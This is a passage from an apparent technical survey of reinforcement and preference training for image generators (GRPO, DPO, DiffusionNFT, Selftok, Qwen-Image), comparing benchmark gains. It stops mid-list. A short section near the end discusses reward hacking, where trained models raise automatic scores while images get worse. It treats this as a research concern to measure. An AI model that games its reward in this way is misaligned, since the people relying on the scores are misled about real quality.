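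Developers can try to adapt the decoder. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training*, retrained a decoder on partly generated images. A fully generated image has no original to compare it with, so they kept some tokens from a real image, had the model generate the rest, and used the real image as the target. On ImageNet, FID fell from 1.60 to 1.36. The method also helped continuous tokenizers with diffusion generators, so this mismatch is not limited to discrete tokens.

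The other option is to adapt the generator. Liao, He and colleagues (2025), in *VA-π*, did this with a reward for accurate pixels:

1. They take a real image and corrupt some of its tokens.
2. The model predicts each token from the partly corrupted tokens before it. Sampling from these predictions gives eight versions of the image.
3. The frozen decoder turns each version into a picture. The reward is higher the more closely the picture resembles the original.
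4. GRPO reinforces the better versions, while an ordinary next-token loss keeps the model close to what it had already learned.

On a LlamaGen model with 1.4 billion parameters, 25 minutes of this training lowered FID from 14.36 to 7.65 without guidance. Both parts of the objective were necessary, since the next-token loss alone left FID at 14.17 and the pixel reward alone raised it to 38.63. With guidance, FID fell only from 2.37 to 2.28, so guidance apparently hides much of the problem.

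Liao and colleagues also tried retraining the decoder. A short run changed almost nothing, and a longer one raised FID to 22.99. This shows that adapting the decoder can make results worse, but it doesn't refute Qiu and colleagues, who used a different recipe and tokenizer.

The same reward raised the GenEval score of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.725 to 0.744, a gain small enough to be partly chance. The FID result is stronger evidence, and it also comes from a model trained with LlamaGen's kind of tokens and one score per picture.

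### What the X-Omni scores compare

The finished X-Omni does well against other systems, including FLUX.1-dev, the model behind its decoder:

| Test | X-Omni | GPT-4o | Janus-Pro | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench | 87.65 | 86.23 | 84.19 | 84.00 |
| GenEval | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| OneIG-Bench, English lettering | 0.901 | 0.857 | 0.001 | 0.523 |
| OneIG-Bench, Chinese lettering | 0.895 | 0.650 | 0.148 | – |
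| LongText-Bench, English | 0.900 | 0.956 | 0.019 | 0.607 |
| LongText-Bench, Chinese | 0.814 | 0.619 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

None of these numbers isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the systems differ in size, data and design. X-Omni's GenEval score also depends on rewriting the prompts, and its Chinese scores come from a version with extra training on Chinese data. Geng and colleagues created LongText-Bench themselves, with 160 prompts for signs, posters, slides and similar images.

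Their direct evidence for the effect of training is rising reward curves and sample pictures. They report that before reinforcement learning the model misspelt words, ignored details of the prompt and drew distorted bodies. The last of these is a failure of anatomy, so this is one of the few places in the literature where the disputed qualities come up. But the developers chose the samples and didn't measure anatomy.

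### Two systems with scores from before and after

UniAR, from Fudan University and Alibaba's Qwen Team, divides the work between language model and decoder more strictly than X-Omni does. Peng, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* that X-Omni's decoder receives the written prompt along with the tokens. That decoder could therefore correct some of the language model's mistakes. UniAR's decoder receives only the tokens, so the wording of a sign in the image, for example, has to come from the tokens.

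Peng and colleagues trained UniAR with GRPO on 32 prompts per step and 16 images per prompt. The rewards were similar to X-Omni's, except that an object detector checked the content. Over 500 steps, the English lettering score on OneIG-Bench rose from 0.711 to 0.840. Another 100 steps at a higher resolution raised it to 0.873. The tokenizer and decoder were frozen throughout, so the gain came from the model generating better tokens.

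UniAR is also an extreme case of a loss that splits into small terms. At each step, its language model generates a 2 by 2 block of positions. Each position has a 64-bit feature from each of four encoder layers, and the model predicts all 1,024 bits in the block separately. A 512 by 512 pixel image takes 256 steps, so its log-probability is a sum of about 262,000 terms. Training with only one score per image still improved the model's spelling.

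GRPO needs varied images to compare, but errors tend to build up when a model samples at a higher temperature to produce them. Peng and colleagues addressed this in UniAR's pretraining by flipping random bits in the image tokens the model received as context while keeping the correct bits as its targets. The model learned to continue sensibly after a mistake, and its images stayed coherent at higher temperatures.

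The other system, *ARM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University and ByteDance, uses a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, 65,536 possible tokens and a decoder based on FLUX.1-dev. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained the language model with GRPO, first on generating images, then on editing them, and finally on both. OpenAI's o3 judged whether generated images had the right objects, attributes and positions. GPT-4.1 judged how well each edit followed the instruction, how well it preserved the rest of the image, and how good the result looked overall.

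| Measure | Before GRPO | After training on generation | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| DPG-Bench | 84.48 | 85.57 | 86.00 |
| WISE (prompts that require world knowledge) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GEdit-Bench (editing by instruction) | 5.75 | 5.92 | 6.68 |
| MMMU (understanding) | 40.2 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| POPE (understanding) | 87.28 | 87.56 | 87.11 |

Training on generation improved editing slightly and barely changed understanding. GenEval's position score rose from 0.75 to 0.89 over the three stages, so GRPO improved layout here, as it had in LongCat-Next.

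GEdit-Bench also scores content and appearance separately. Semantic consistency, which covers whether the edit is correct, rose from 5.73 to 6.85. Perceptual quality barely changed, from 7.67 to 7.68, even though the editing reward included visual quality and GPT-4.1 supplied both that reward and the test scores. Perceptual quality started higher, so it had less room to improve. Another possible reason is that appearance depends mostly on the decoder, which GRPO didn't train.

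### What the decoder contributes

Wang and colleagues tested the decoder's role by replacing FLUX.1-dev with SANA 1.5, a diffusion model with 1.6 billion parameters, while keeping the same tokenizer. The two decoders gave very similar results when rebuilding a real image from its tokens, but differed more on tokens that the language model had generated. Layout and objects hardly depended on the decoder. FLUX.1-dev produced sharper details and more consistent lettering, while SANA 1.5 more often blurred textures and distorted characters.

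The larger difference with generated tokens is expected given the mismatch, because a stronger decoder may cope better with odd combinations. However, the comparison includes only example images, not scores.

These systems are poor evidence that discrete tokens alone can produce attractive pictures, because a continuous diffusion model produces the fine visual detail. They are much better evidence that preference training can improve the content and arrangement that discrete tokens encode, because the decoder was the same before and after training. Composition is part of layout, so tokens should be able to encode it, but none of the before-and-after tests on UniAR or ARM measures composition separately.

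### BLIP3o-NEXT and the case for borrowed software

BLIP3o-NEXT, from October 2025, is a smaller system with about 3 billion parameters. Salesforce Research combined a Qwen3 language model with SANA 1.5. Chen and colleagues, who built it, favor discrete tokens mainly because existing software for reinforcement learning on language models needs few changes to handle them. A language model can also store and reuse its calculations for earlier tokens, whereas a diffusion model has to process the whole image again at each denoising step. They found reinforcement learning slower on diffusion models for this reason, though they hadn't used methods that speed up diffusion.

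BLIP3o-NEXT trained one version of its model with GRPO on the prompts that Flow-GRPO had used for GenEval. This version scored 0.91, above the 0.87 of Qwen-Image, which has nine times as many parameters. But the training optimized directly for GenEval, and the paper gives no score for the same model before GRPO, though the reward curve and sample images show improvement. Flow-GRPO had already reached 0.95 with a continuous model, so discrete tokens are convenient but have no clear advantage in the final score.

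X-Omni's decoder receives each token's fixed codebook vector, while BLIP3o-NEXT's decoder receives the language model's internal state at each token, which depends on the model's weights. In BLIP3o-NEXT, the same 729 tokens can therefore produce a different picture after GRPO, even though the decoder is frozen. GRPO doesn't optimise this side effect, because its update is computed only through the tokens' probabilities.

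Chen and colleagues conclude that most ways of connecting a language model to a diffusion model perform about equally well, as long as the design is simple, fast and easy to scale. They offer this as an observation, without a controlled comparison. They recommend applying reinforcement learning to whichever part does most of the generating, which is the language model in BLIP3o-NEXT and the diffusion network in Qwen-Image, where the language model mainly encodes the prompt. Either way, they expect the choice of algorithm to matter less than the reward, which has to balance image quality, agreement with the prompt and human taste.

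### GLM-Image splits the reward

The Chinese company Z.ai trained both the language model and the decoder of GLM-Image, which it released in January 2026. The model reuses X-Omni's tokenizer. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-Image* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter language model first generates about 256 tokens as a compact version of the image, then between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens for the full resolution. The compact version gives it a plan of the whole picture before it generates the details, a step Janus-Pro lacks. The 7-billion-parameter decoder then produces the pixels.

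Z.ai's "decoupled reinforcement learning" applies GRPO to the language model and the decoder with different feedback. The language model learns from what the model card calls "low-frequency" signals about aesthetics and agreement with the prompt, and the decoder from "high-frequency" signals about fine detail and accurate lettering. In image processing, low frequencies are broad shapes and areas of colour, and high frequencies are edges and textures.

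DeepLearning.AI's *Refining Words in Pictures* (2026) lists the individual rewards. For the language model, a vision-language model scores agreement with the prompt, a text-recognition model scores legibility, and HPSv3 scores visual appeal. For the decoder, the rewards are based on similarity to a reference image, legibility, and a model's check that hands are anatomically correct.

Splitting the reward makes sense because a diffusion decoder starts from random noise. The same tokens might lead to a well-formed hand in one picture and a bad one in the next. If the score for the hand goes to the language model, training rewards or punishes its tokens for something they didn't determine. If the tokens and the decoder's noise contribute equally to the variation in scores, the correlation between the score and the quality of the tokens is only about 0.71. Larger groups of images would average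 out the variation caused by the decoder, but separate rewards can keep some of it out of the language model's score in the first place.

Z.ai's decision to apply its hand reward to the decoder also bears on the dispute about anatomy. If the few tokens that cover a hand don't specify the position of each finger, no reward can make the language model control it. The limit would then be how much the tokenizer records, not the form of the loss. But Z.ai doesn't report trying the hand reward on the language model, so it may have chosen the decoder for convenience.

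We can't tell from the published scores whether the split helped. GLM-Image scored 0.952 for English and 0.979 for Chinese on LongText-Bench, well above X-Omni, but its 84.78 on DPG-Bench was below X-Omni's 87.65. Its decoder also has a text module that encodes the shapes of the requested characters, which may explain much of its strength in lettering. Z.ai published neither scores from before reinforcement learning nor a version with a single shared reward. As *Refining Words in Pictures* notes, Z.ai also didn't publish any tests of aesthetic quality, although aesthetics was a training goal.

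### Fresh images and fixed pairs

All of these developers used GRPO on newly generated images, one of the two remedies that Rao and Rachuri propose. Their gains, like LongCat-Next's, aren't evidence of how DPO performs on a fixed set of pairs.

Generating fresh images during training is especially useful when the decoder is separate. As training changes which tokens the language model picks, it may produce new combinations that the decoder decodes badly. These flaws show up in the next group of images, where the reward can correct them, whereas a fixed collection contains only the flaws of the model that generated it.

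Pairs that match a photograph with a generated image, like most of those in the failed Janus-Pro run, may be especially unhelpful here. The decoder learned to handle tokens like those of a photograph, but the language model might almost never generate such a sequence. DPO could make that sequence many times more probable and still leave it too rare to appear. GRPO instead adjusts choices that the model actually makes. However, DDO improved VAR with such comparisons, though it used far more images.

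Fixed pairs of the model's own images avoid most of this difficulty. SEED-LLaMA, which also has a frozen diffusion decoder, improved with such pairs in its first round of SILMM. The published reports on the larger systems don't include a DPO run on the same model, so it is unclear how much of X-Omni's improvement a fixed set of its own images could have produced.

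## Selftok: whether the order of tokens decides if rewards work

X-Omni and most of the other discrete models so far generate an image patch by patch, starting at the top left. In *Selftok* (2025), researchers at Huawei argue that this order, rather than discreteness, holds back training with rewards. Their tokenizer also turns an image into discrete tokens, but the tokens don't stand for patches. If they are right, Rao and Rachuri found a real problem with Janus-Pro's tokens but wrongly blamed it on discreteness.

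### Tokens that follow the stages of diffusion

Selftok builds diffusion's order, from broad layout to fine detail, into a sequence of tokens, with a diffusion model as the decoder. In outline, the tokenizer learns like this:

1. An encoder reads the whole image and outputs a sequence of vectors, for example 512 of them, which the tokenizer then quantises.
2. Training adds a random amount of noise to the image.
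3. The decoder receives the noisy image, along with the tokens for the denoising stages that still lie ahead. If the image is pure noise, it gets all the tokens. If the image is nearly clean, it gets only the last few.
4. The encoder and decoder learn together to recover the original image.

The last tokens therefore describe fine detail, because a nearly clean image lacks only that. The first tokens describe the overall structure, which only heavy noise destroys. A language model then generates the tokens from first to last by ordinary next-token prediction, so it determines the overall structure before the details.

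This doesn't make generation faster. At 512 tokens per frame, a one-minute video at 24 frames per second takes 737,280 tokens, and Huawei's researchers call this slowness the method's main limitation.

### Does a later patch spoil an earlier one?

The theoretical case for Selftok rests on the Bellman equation, which describes the value of an unfinished output. Here, value means the average score of the finished images that the current model would make from it:

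value(v₁ … vₜ) = Σ p(v | v₁ … vₜ, prompt) × value(v₁ … vₜ, v)

The sum runs over every possible next token v, and the value of a finished image is its score. The equation supports the policy improvement theorem. Suppose training changes a model so that, at every point in the sequence, its choice of the next token has at least as high an average value as before, measured by the old model's values. Then the new model's average score can't be lower than the old one's.

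Huawei's researchers argue that patch tokens break this guarantee because patches constrain each other in both directions, as a table's legs and top have to fit each other. According to them, when training improves the choice of a later patch, it disturbs earlier patches that it had already optimised. Each Selftok token is supposed to depend only on earlier ones.

However, Selftok also concedes that the chain rule holds for tokens in any order, which undermines much of the argument. At each step, the state consists of the prompt and all the tokens so far, and adding another token doesn't change the earlier ones. The Bellman equation follows from this alone, whether the tokens represent patches, diffusion stages or words.

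With Selftok's tokens, though, training a later choice can make an earlier one outdated. Suppose an image can start with token A or token B. After A, the model is equally likely to finish with a score of 0.9 or 0.1, so A has a value of 0.5. B always leads to 0.6, so the model learns to prefer B. Then it learns to finish well after A, which raises A's value to 0.9 and makes A the better start. B still leads to 0.6, so the results haven't got worse, and further training can shift the preference to A as long as the model still tries A now and then.

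A real network can also lose the guarantee because it uses the same weights for every token, so an update meant for token 400 affects token 10 as well. Language models and Selftok have this problem too.

The NeurIPS version, *Selftok-Zero*, repeats the strong claim that patch tokens don't satisfy the Bellman equation. It also argues that diffusion models aren't ready for reinforcement learning, because it is hard to work back from a finished image to the steps that produced it. Flow-GRPO avoids this problem by recording the steps as the model takes them.

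### The same rewards on Selftok and Janus-Pro

Huawei's researchers also tested their claim by training two models with the same reinforcement learning process, a simplified form of GRPO. One model generates Selftok's tokens, and the other is the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro.

For short prompts about objects, the reward came from a program that used an object detector to check properties such as number, colour and position. For longer descriptions, it came from a vision-language model that answered questions about details in the image. GenEval and DPG-Bench score images in similar ways, so both models trained for something very close to the test.

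| Model | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 79 → 85 | 83.48 → 84.49 |
| Selftok | 74 → 95 | 81.80 → 85.57 |

The introduction of *Selftok* gives the final GenEval score as 92 instead of 95, so the gain is either 18 or 21 points, at least three times Janus-Pro's gain. Selftok overtook Janus-Pro on both tests after starting behind.

Janus-Pro still improved by 6 points in Huawei's own experiment, so patch tokens didn't stop the rewards from working. This doesn't refute the theory, because a model can improve without a guarantee that it will. But many other models with patch tokens have also improved, including ARM, UniAR and the test version of LongCat-Next, so if the guarantee does fail for patch tokens, the failure has done little visible harm.

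The weaker claim, that rewards work better when tokens run from coarse to fine, may still be true. Huawei's comparison supports it, and the result for Janus-Pro doesn't look unfairly low, since two other groups gained 7 and 8 points from plain GRPO on the same model. But Selftok and Janus-Pro also differ in their language models, training data and decoders, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of Selftok's larger gain came from token order.

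### A controlled test of token order

*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides a better controlled comparison, though it involves searching for good images instead of training on rewards. It uses FlexTok, another tokenizer whose tokens run from coarse to fine. FlexTok orders its tokens by a simpler method than Selftok does. Training cuts off the end of the token sequence at random, and the decoder has to produce a complete image from the remaining tokens.

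In FlexTok, the first token already carries information about the whole picture. When Gao and colleagues decoded the first token alone, several times per token, one token produced images of various plants, another of bags and another of food. In a patch-based model, the first token might encode only a bit of wall in the top left corner.

They compared a 3.4-billion-parameter model trained on FlexTok's tokens with a model trained on patch tokens, using the same data, architecture and amount of compute. Without any search, the two had similar CLIP scores. Gao and colleagues then tried three kinds of search on 300 COCO captions:

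- **Best-of-N** chose from up to 50 complete images.
- **Beam search** keeps the five best unfinished images, tries ten next tokens for each, scores the results and again keeps the best five.
- **Lookahead search** works like beam search but completes each image before scoring it.

Best-of-N and lookahead search helped both models about equally. Beam search helped the FlexTok model much more and did little for the other model. This makes sense because beam search scores unfinished images, and you can't tell much about the rest of a picture from its top few rows.

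The best-of-N result casts doubt on Selftok's claim about token order. Best-of-N search scores only complete images, as standard GRPO does, and token order made little difference to it. Order could still matter for training, because a network has to learn which early choices lead to good images, and best-of-N search involves no learning. But the search results suggest that ordered tokens would help most with a reward that scores unfinished images, like the one DenseGRPO uses for diffusion.

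Gao and colleagues also tested Infinity, which generates an image at increasing resolutions. Infinity gained more from search than Janus, the predecessor of Janus-Pro, but less than FlexTok. Token order therefore seems to be a matter of degree. GLM-Image, which generates a compact version of the picture before the full one, probably also falls between Janus and FlexTok.

### Which patch tokens should count more

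A developer can keep the patches and change how much each one counts in training. Three methods from 2025 and 2026, all starting from Janus-Pro, do this instead of giving every token the same advantage.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Critical-token Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Image Generation*, train on only about 30% of the tokens. Their method, GCPO, combines three groups, each a tenth of the image:

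- **The earliest tokens.** In example images, disturbing the first 58 tokens changed the overall structure, whereas disturbing 58 tokens in the middle changed only local details.
- **Tokens along contours.** GCPO finds these through entropy, which measures how undecided the model is about a token: H = −Σ p log p, summed over all codebook entries. High entropy sometimes marked the background and sometimes the main object, so the level alone wasn't a useful guide. Sharp changes in entropy between neighbouring patches were more reliable, because they tended to follow the outlines of objects.
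- **Tokens that vary within the group.** GCPO compares the codebook vectors at the same position in all images generated for a prompt and picks the positions where they are least alike.

The first finding complicates the contrast with Selftok, because early patch tokens also influence the whole picture, though the model has to choose them before the rest of the picture exists.

GCPO also adjusts each selected token's advantage according to how far the model's confidence has moved from the reference model's. In the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, this adjustment mattered at least as much as the selection. Plain GRPO on all tokens reached 0.84 on GenEval, training on only the selected tokens reached 0.83, and adding the adjustment raised that to 0.85. Training on the other 70% of the tokens did worse than training on the selected 30%. Most of the useful signal therefore seems to come from a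 minority of the tokens, but leaving out the rest doesn't by itself improve the model.

*STAGE* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on tokens that receive contradictory training signals. If a good and a bad image share the same patch of grass, GRPO pushes the model towards the grass in one image and away from it in the other. STAGE compares each token with the tokens at the same position in images whose advantage has the opposite sign. The more similar they are, the less the token counts in training, and identical tokens don't count at all. STAGE also holds similar tokens closer to the reference model.

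A second part of STAGE rewards the best images in a group for keeping the model's average entropy close to the reference model's. GenEval's reward often gives very different images the same score, which can make the model's entropy swing during training. This entropy reward raised plain GRPO's GenEval score from 0.86 to 0.87, and the weighting added another 0.01.

*From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does use the level of entropy. Its method, EG-GRPO, builds on that of T2I-R1, a GRPO-trained version of Janus-Pro that writes a plan in words before it generates the image. In EG-GRPO, the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy get no reward signal, so training leaves the model's most confident choices mostly alone. The 50% with the highest entropy get a bonus added to their advantage. For instance, if a token has an advantage of −1 and a bonus of 0.3,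 training uses −0.7. The bonus favours whichever token the model happened to pick, which tends to make the model more certain over time.

### How much the weighting gains

These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro. The T2I-CompBench figures are averages over colour, shape and texture:

| Method | Test | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCPO | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
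| STAGE | GenEval | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| EG-GRPO | T2I-CompBench | 49.4 | 72.7 | 74.1 |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the improvement in every row, and the weighting adds between one and three points. Most of GCPO's gain over ordinary GRPO came from counting, which rose from 0.71 to 0.90. GCPO's lead was larger on T2I-CompBench, which differs more from its training prompts. It scored 0.52 against 0.40 for shape and 0.38 against 0.25 for positions.

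The evidence for EG-GRPO is the weakest. Its gain of 1.4 points over ordinary GRPO could easily reflect some other difference between the runs, because the figure for ordinary GRPO comes from the released T2I-R1 model, not a new run. When Song and colleagues applied their weighting only to the image tokens, the average fell to 68.5, four points below ordinary GRPO. Applying it only to the written plan gave 70.4. They suspect that treating one kind of token differently unbalances the training.

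The three methods disagree on what makes a token important. Song and colleagues rely on the level of entropy, which Zhang and colleagues had found an unreliable guide to an image's structure. Tokens that differ between the images in a group have the most consistent support, since both GCPO and STAGE favour them.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Janus-Pro with HPS as the reward, which gives some evidence about how the images look. They evaluated the result with three scores not used in training. After ordinary GRPO, ImageReward rose from 0.68 to 0.99, PickScore from 21.82 to 22.12, and DeQA, an automatic rating of image quality, from 3.55 to 3.70. GCPO's scores were almost the same, at 1.01, 22.10 and 3.73. So a single reward per image was enough to improve patch-token images on other automatic measures, and GCPO's token selection made little difference. PickScore had stayed flat in Rao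 and Rachuri's DPO run.

Token weighting made more difference when the reward ignored appearance. Ma and colleagues found that long training on GenEval's reward could damage the structure of familiar objects such as bicycles, especially with a high learning rate and a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model. Even at their normal settings, ordinary GRPO lowered ImageReward from 0.76 to 0.67 while raising the GenEval score. ImageReward was 0.74 with the entropy reward, and 0.80 with both the entropy reward and token weighting.

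## Qwen-Image: preference training on continuous latents

Rao and Rachuri suggested continuous representations as one way around the failure they had seen on Janus-Pro. Qwen-Image is a better test of that advice than DreamLLM because its preference training updates the diffusion network that generates its latent. The Qwen Team trained that network first with DPO on human choices between images, then with Flow-GRPO on rewards.

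### Two networks, one of them frozen

Qwen2.5-VL, the frozen vision-language model, passes the output of its last layer to the diffusion network. When a user wants to edit a picture, the picture goes to both Qwen2.5-VL, which extracts its content, and the VAE, which preserves its appearance. The diffusion network can also do some tasks that normally count as understanding, such as estimating how far away each part of a scene is by drawing a depth map.

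According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, a unified model requires mastering understanding, mastering generation and then integrating them. The Qwen Team sees Qwen2.5-VL as meeting the first requirement and Qwen-Image as meeting the second. The combined system is unified in what it can do, but not in its weights. Qwen2.5-VL stays frozen, so preference training on images can't change the quality of its answers. Qwen-Image is therefore useful evidence about continuous latents, but not about whether training on images interferes with understanding.

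### DPO with human choices

DPO on diffusion models began in 2023, when Wallace and colleagues used Diffusion-DPO to train Stable Diffusion XL on about 851,000 preference pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of human choices between generated images. People preferred the trained model's images in about 70% of comparisons. The dataset had almost 3,000 times as many pairs as the 288 that Rao and Rachuri used on Janus-Pro. DPO doesn't always need so many, since Show-o improved with pairs from 5,000 prompts. But the success of Diffusion-DPO gives no reason to think a continuous model would have learned much from 288 pairs.

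Before DPO, the Qwen Team fine-tuned Qwen-Image on images that people had selected for being clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic. The team then collected preference pairs in two ways:

- **Prompts without a reference image.** The model generated several images from different random noise. Annotators picked the best and the worst, or marked the whole set as unsatisfactory.
- **Prompts with a reference image.** Annotators compared the generated images with a "gold" image. If the difference was large, they marked the worst generated image as rejected, and the gold image could serve as the chosen one.

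The second kind resembles Rao and Rachuri's pairs, which each contain a real photograph and a generated image. The Qwen Team doesn't report how well each kind worked or how many pairs it used in total.

Qwen-Image uses DPO for most of its preference training and Flow-GRPO only for a smaller final refinement. One reason is compute, since a Diffusion-DPO update takes only four network evaluations per pair, whereas GRPO first has to generate a group of images, with many evaluations for each.

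These are the GenEval scores before and after both stages:

| GenEval category | After fine-tuning | After DPO and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Colours | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Colours on the right objects | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Overall | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The overall gain of four points is smaller than the seven or eight that plain GRPO produced on Janus-Pro, but Qwen-Image started higher. The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from DPO, because it has no scores for the model between the two stages.

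It also doesn't measure how the pictures look, although human annotators had picked the best and worst images. The Qwen Team ran a public arena in which people chose between images from two anonymous models, and Qwen-Image came third of six. But it competed against other companies' models, so the ranking doesn't measure what preference training changed.

### Flow-GRPO with one reward at a time

Liu and colleagues reported more detailed results from their Flow-GRPO experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained a separate version of the model for each of three rewards.

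The first version, whose GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, learned from GenEval's own scoring. Its training prompts came from the same templates as the test prompts, though Liu and colleagues removed any that differed from a test prompt only in the order of the objects. About 70% of the training prompts were about object positions or counting. The model became better at following prompts, while four automatic measures of image quality stayed about the same.

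The second version learned to write requested words on signs. Its reward was

reward = max(1 − edits needed / number of characters requested, 0)

If the prompt asks for "OPEN" and the sign reads "OPFN", the reward is 0.75, because correcting the text takes one edit in four characters. After training on 20,000 prompts, accuracy on 1,000 other prompts rose from 59% to 92%.

With the third reward, PickScore, Liu and colleagues found that the penalty for drifting from the reference model was essential. Without it, image quality did not decline, but the model produced much the same picture every time. With a suitable penalty, training could reach the same reward without this loss of variety, though it took longer.

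Liu and colleagues also report that Flow-GRPO clearly beat versions of DPO for flow models, including one that kept generating new pairs during training. On Janus-Pro, which uses discrete tokens, DPO scored higher on T2I-CompBench but GRPO scored higher on GenEval. Generating new images during training therefore seems to help at least as much with continuous latents as with discrete tokens.

### DiffusionNFT: learning from finished images

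Flow-GRPO needs a random sampler because it has to compute a probability for every denoising step. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, avoid this by training on the finished images. Their method has four steps:

1. The model generates 24 images for a prompt with any sampler, including the ordinary deterministic one, and a reward model gives each image a score R.
2. The score becomes a number r between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is the group's average:

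   r = 0.5 + 0.5 × clip((R − group average) / Z, −1, 1)

   Z adjusts for the scale of the reward.
3. As in ordinary flow-matching training, the method adds random noise to each finished image. The correct velocity u, which points from the image to the noise, is then easy to calculate.
4. Training changes the network's predicted velocity v to reduce

   r × ‖v⁺ − u‖² + (1 − r) × ‖v⁻ − u‖²

   v⁺ = (1 − β) v_old + β v

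   v⁻ = (1 + β) v_old − β v

Here v_old is the prediction of the older copy of the model that generated the images. With β = 1, which Zheng and colleagues used in some runs, v⁺ is the current prediction and v⁻ is that prediction reflected through v_old.

Suppose the velocity is a single number, the old model predicts 0, and the correct value for this image is 1. If the new model predicts v, the loss is r(v − 1)² + (1 − r)(v + 1)², which is lowest at v = 2r − 1. For an image with the top score, r is 1 and the prediction moves towards 1, so the model learns to produce more images like it. For an image with the lowest score, r is 0 and the prediction moves towards −1. For an average image, r is 0.5 and the prediction stays at 0.

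When Zheng and colleagues removed the term for bad images, the reward collapsed almost at once, although language models can learn well from good examples alone. The copy that generates images also had to lag behind the model in training, because updating it immediately gave quick progress at first but later made training unstable.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without guidance, DiffusionNFT raised GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations. Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 iterations to reach 0.95 with guidance, which alone raises the untrained model's score to 0.63. In four single-reward comparisons, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO.

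DiffusionNFT outperforms Flow-GRPO without using any probabilities, which weakens one argument for discrete tokens, that their probabilities are exact. Its loss is a sum of local terms weighted by a single score for the whole image, much as in GRPO on tokens, and it still works well.

### When the reward rises and something else falls

Any method that maximises an automatic score risks reward hacking, in which images score better but look worse. In their survey of GRPO for generation models, Liu and colleagues describe reward models for images as especially vulnerable to it. Zheng and colleagues compared three Flow-GRPO models, each trained on one reward, with a DiffusionNFT model trained on five. The rewards in the row labels follow from which score rose most:

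| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | Lettering | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 0.274 | 5.32 | 1.06 |
| Flow-GRPO on lettering | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.280 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 0.316 | 5.90 | 1.29 |
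| DiffusionNFT on five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.331 | 6.01 | 1.49 |

Training on PickScore lowered GenEval from 0.63 to 0.54, so the images matched their prompts less accurately. But HPS, the aesthetic score and ImageReward all rose. These also model human taste, and none of them was used as the reward, so this looks more like a trade-off between accuracy and attractiveness than pure reward hacking. However, these models share some flaws, and only human raters could rule out that training had exploited one.

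The DiffusionNFT row shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable. The model was trained on five rewards (GenEval, text rendering, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPS), and none of its scores in the table fell. The aesthetic score and ImageReward are the fairest tests here because this model wasn't trained on them either.

ImageReward also rose when Zhang and colleagues used HPS to train Janus-Pro, which uses discrete tokens. By automatic measures of taste, training on a single score per image can improve how pictures look with either continuous or discrete representations.

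### Qwen-Image-2.0-RL: rewards for composition and anatomy

Few of the rewards in earlier experiments dealt explicitly with composition or anatomy. In June 2026, Xu and colleagues presented Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, the successor model after reinforcement learning, with rewards for both. They fine-tuned vision-language models to score generated images in three ways:

- The **alignment reward** checks that the right objects are present in the right number, then their attributes, positions and actions. An image that fails the most important checks gets a low score however good it looks.
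- The **aesthetic reward** covers balanced composition, realistic light, texture and overall coherence.
- The **portrait reward** covers attractive faces and realistic skin and hair. It also looks for wrong numbers of fingers, distorted features and unnatural body proportions.

For image editing, one reward checks whether the model followed the instruction, and another checks whether a person's face still looks like the same person.

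Xu and colleagues also compared a reward model trained on annotators' choices between two images with one trained to predict annotators' ratings of single images from 1 to 5. Using the ratings led to better-looking images with fewer flaws. They suggest that this is because a rating records how good an image is, whereas a choice records only which of two is better. That is plausible, but they support it with example pictures, and the annotators' instructions also differed. Those choosing between images had to put agreement with the prompt first, while those rating single images judged only quality and realism.

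To combine the rewards, they compute an advantage for each one within the group and add these up with weights:

A = w₁(R₁ − average₁)/s₁ + w₂(R₂ − average₂)/s₂ + …

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. Suppose one image scores 2 for alignment and 3.1 for portraits, and another scores 4 and 2.9. With raw scores, the second image wins easily, by 6.9 to 5.1. After normalisation, each difference counts equally, so with equal weights the images tie. No reward can dominate just because its scores vary more, but a tiny and perhaps meaningless difference can then count as much as a large one.

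Xu and colleagues describe both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT but don't say which they used to train the final model. They generated training images with a deterministic sampler, which fits DiffusionNFT but not standard Flow-GRPO. Each image took 40 denoising steps, or about 80 network evaluations if guidance ran the network twice per step, as it normally does. This much computation helps explain why BLIP3o-NEXT found reinforcement learning slower on diffusion models.

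### What went wrong, and what improved

Three training setups failed before Xu and colleagues found one that worked:

- With guidance both when generating images and when updating the model, training became unstable, and the images eventually collapsed into incoherence.
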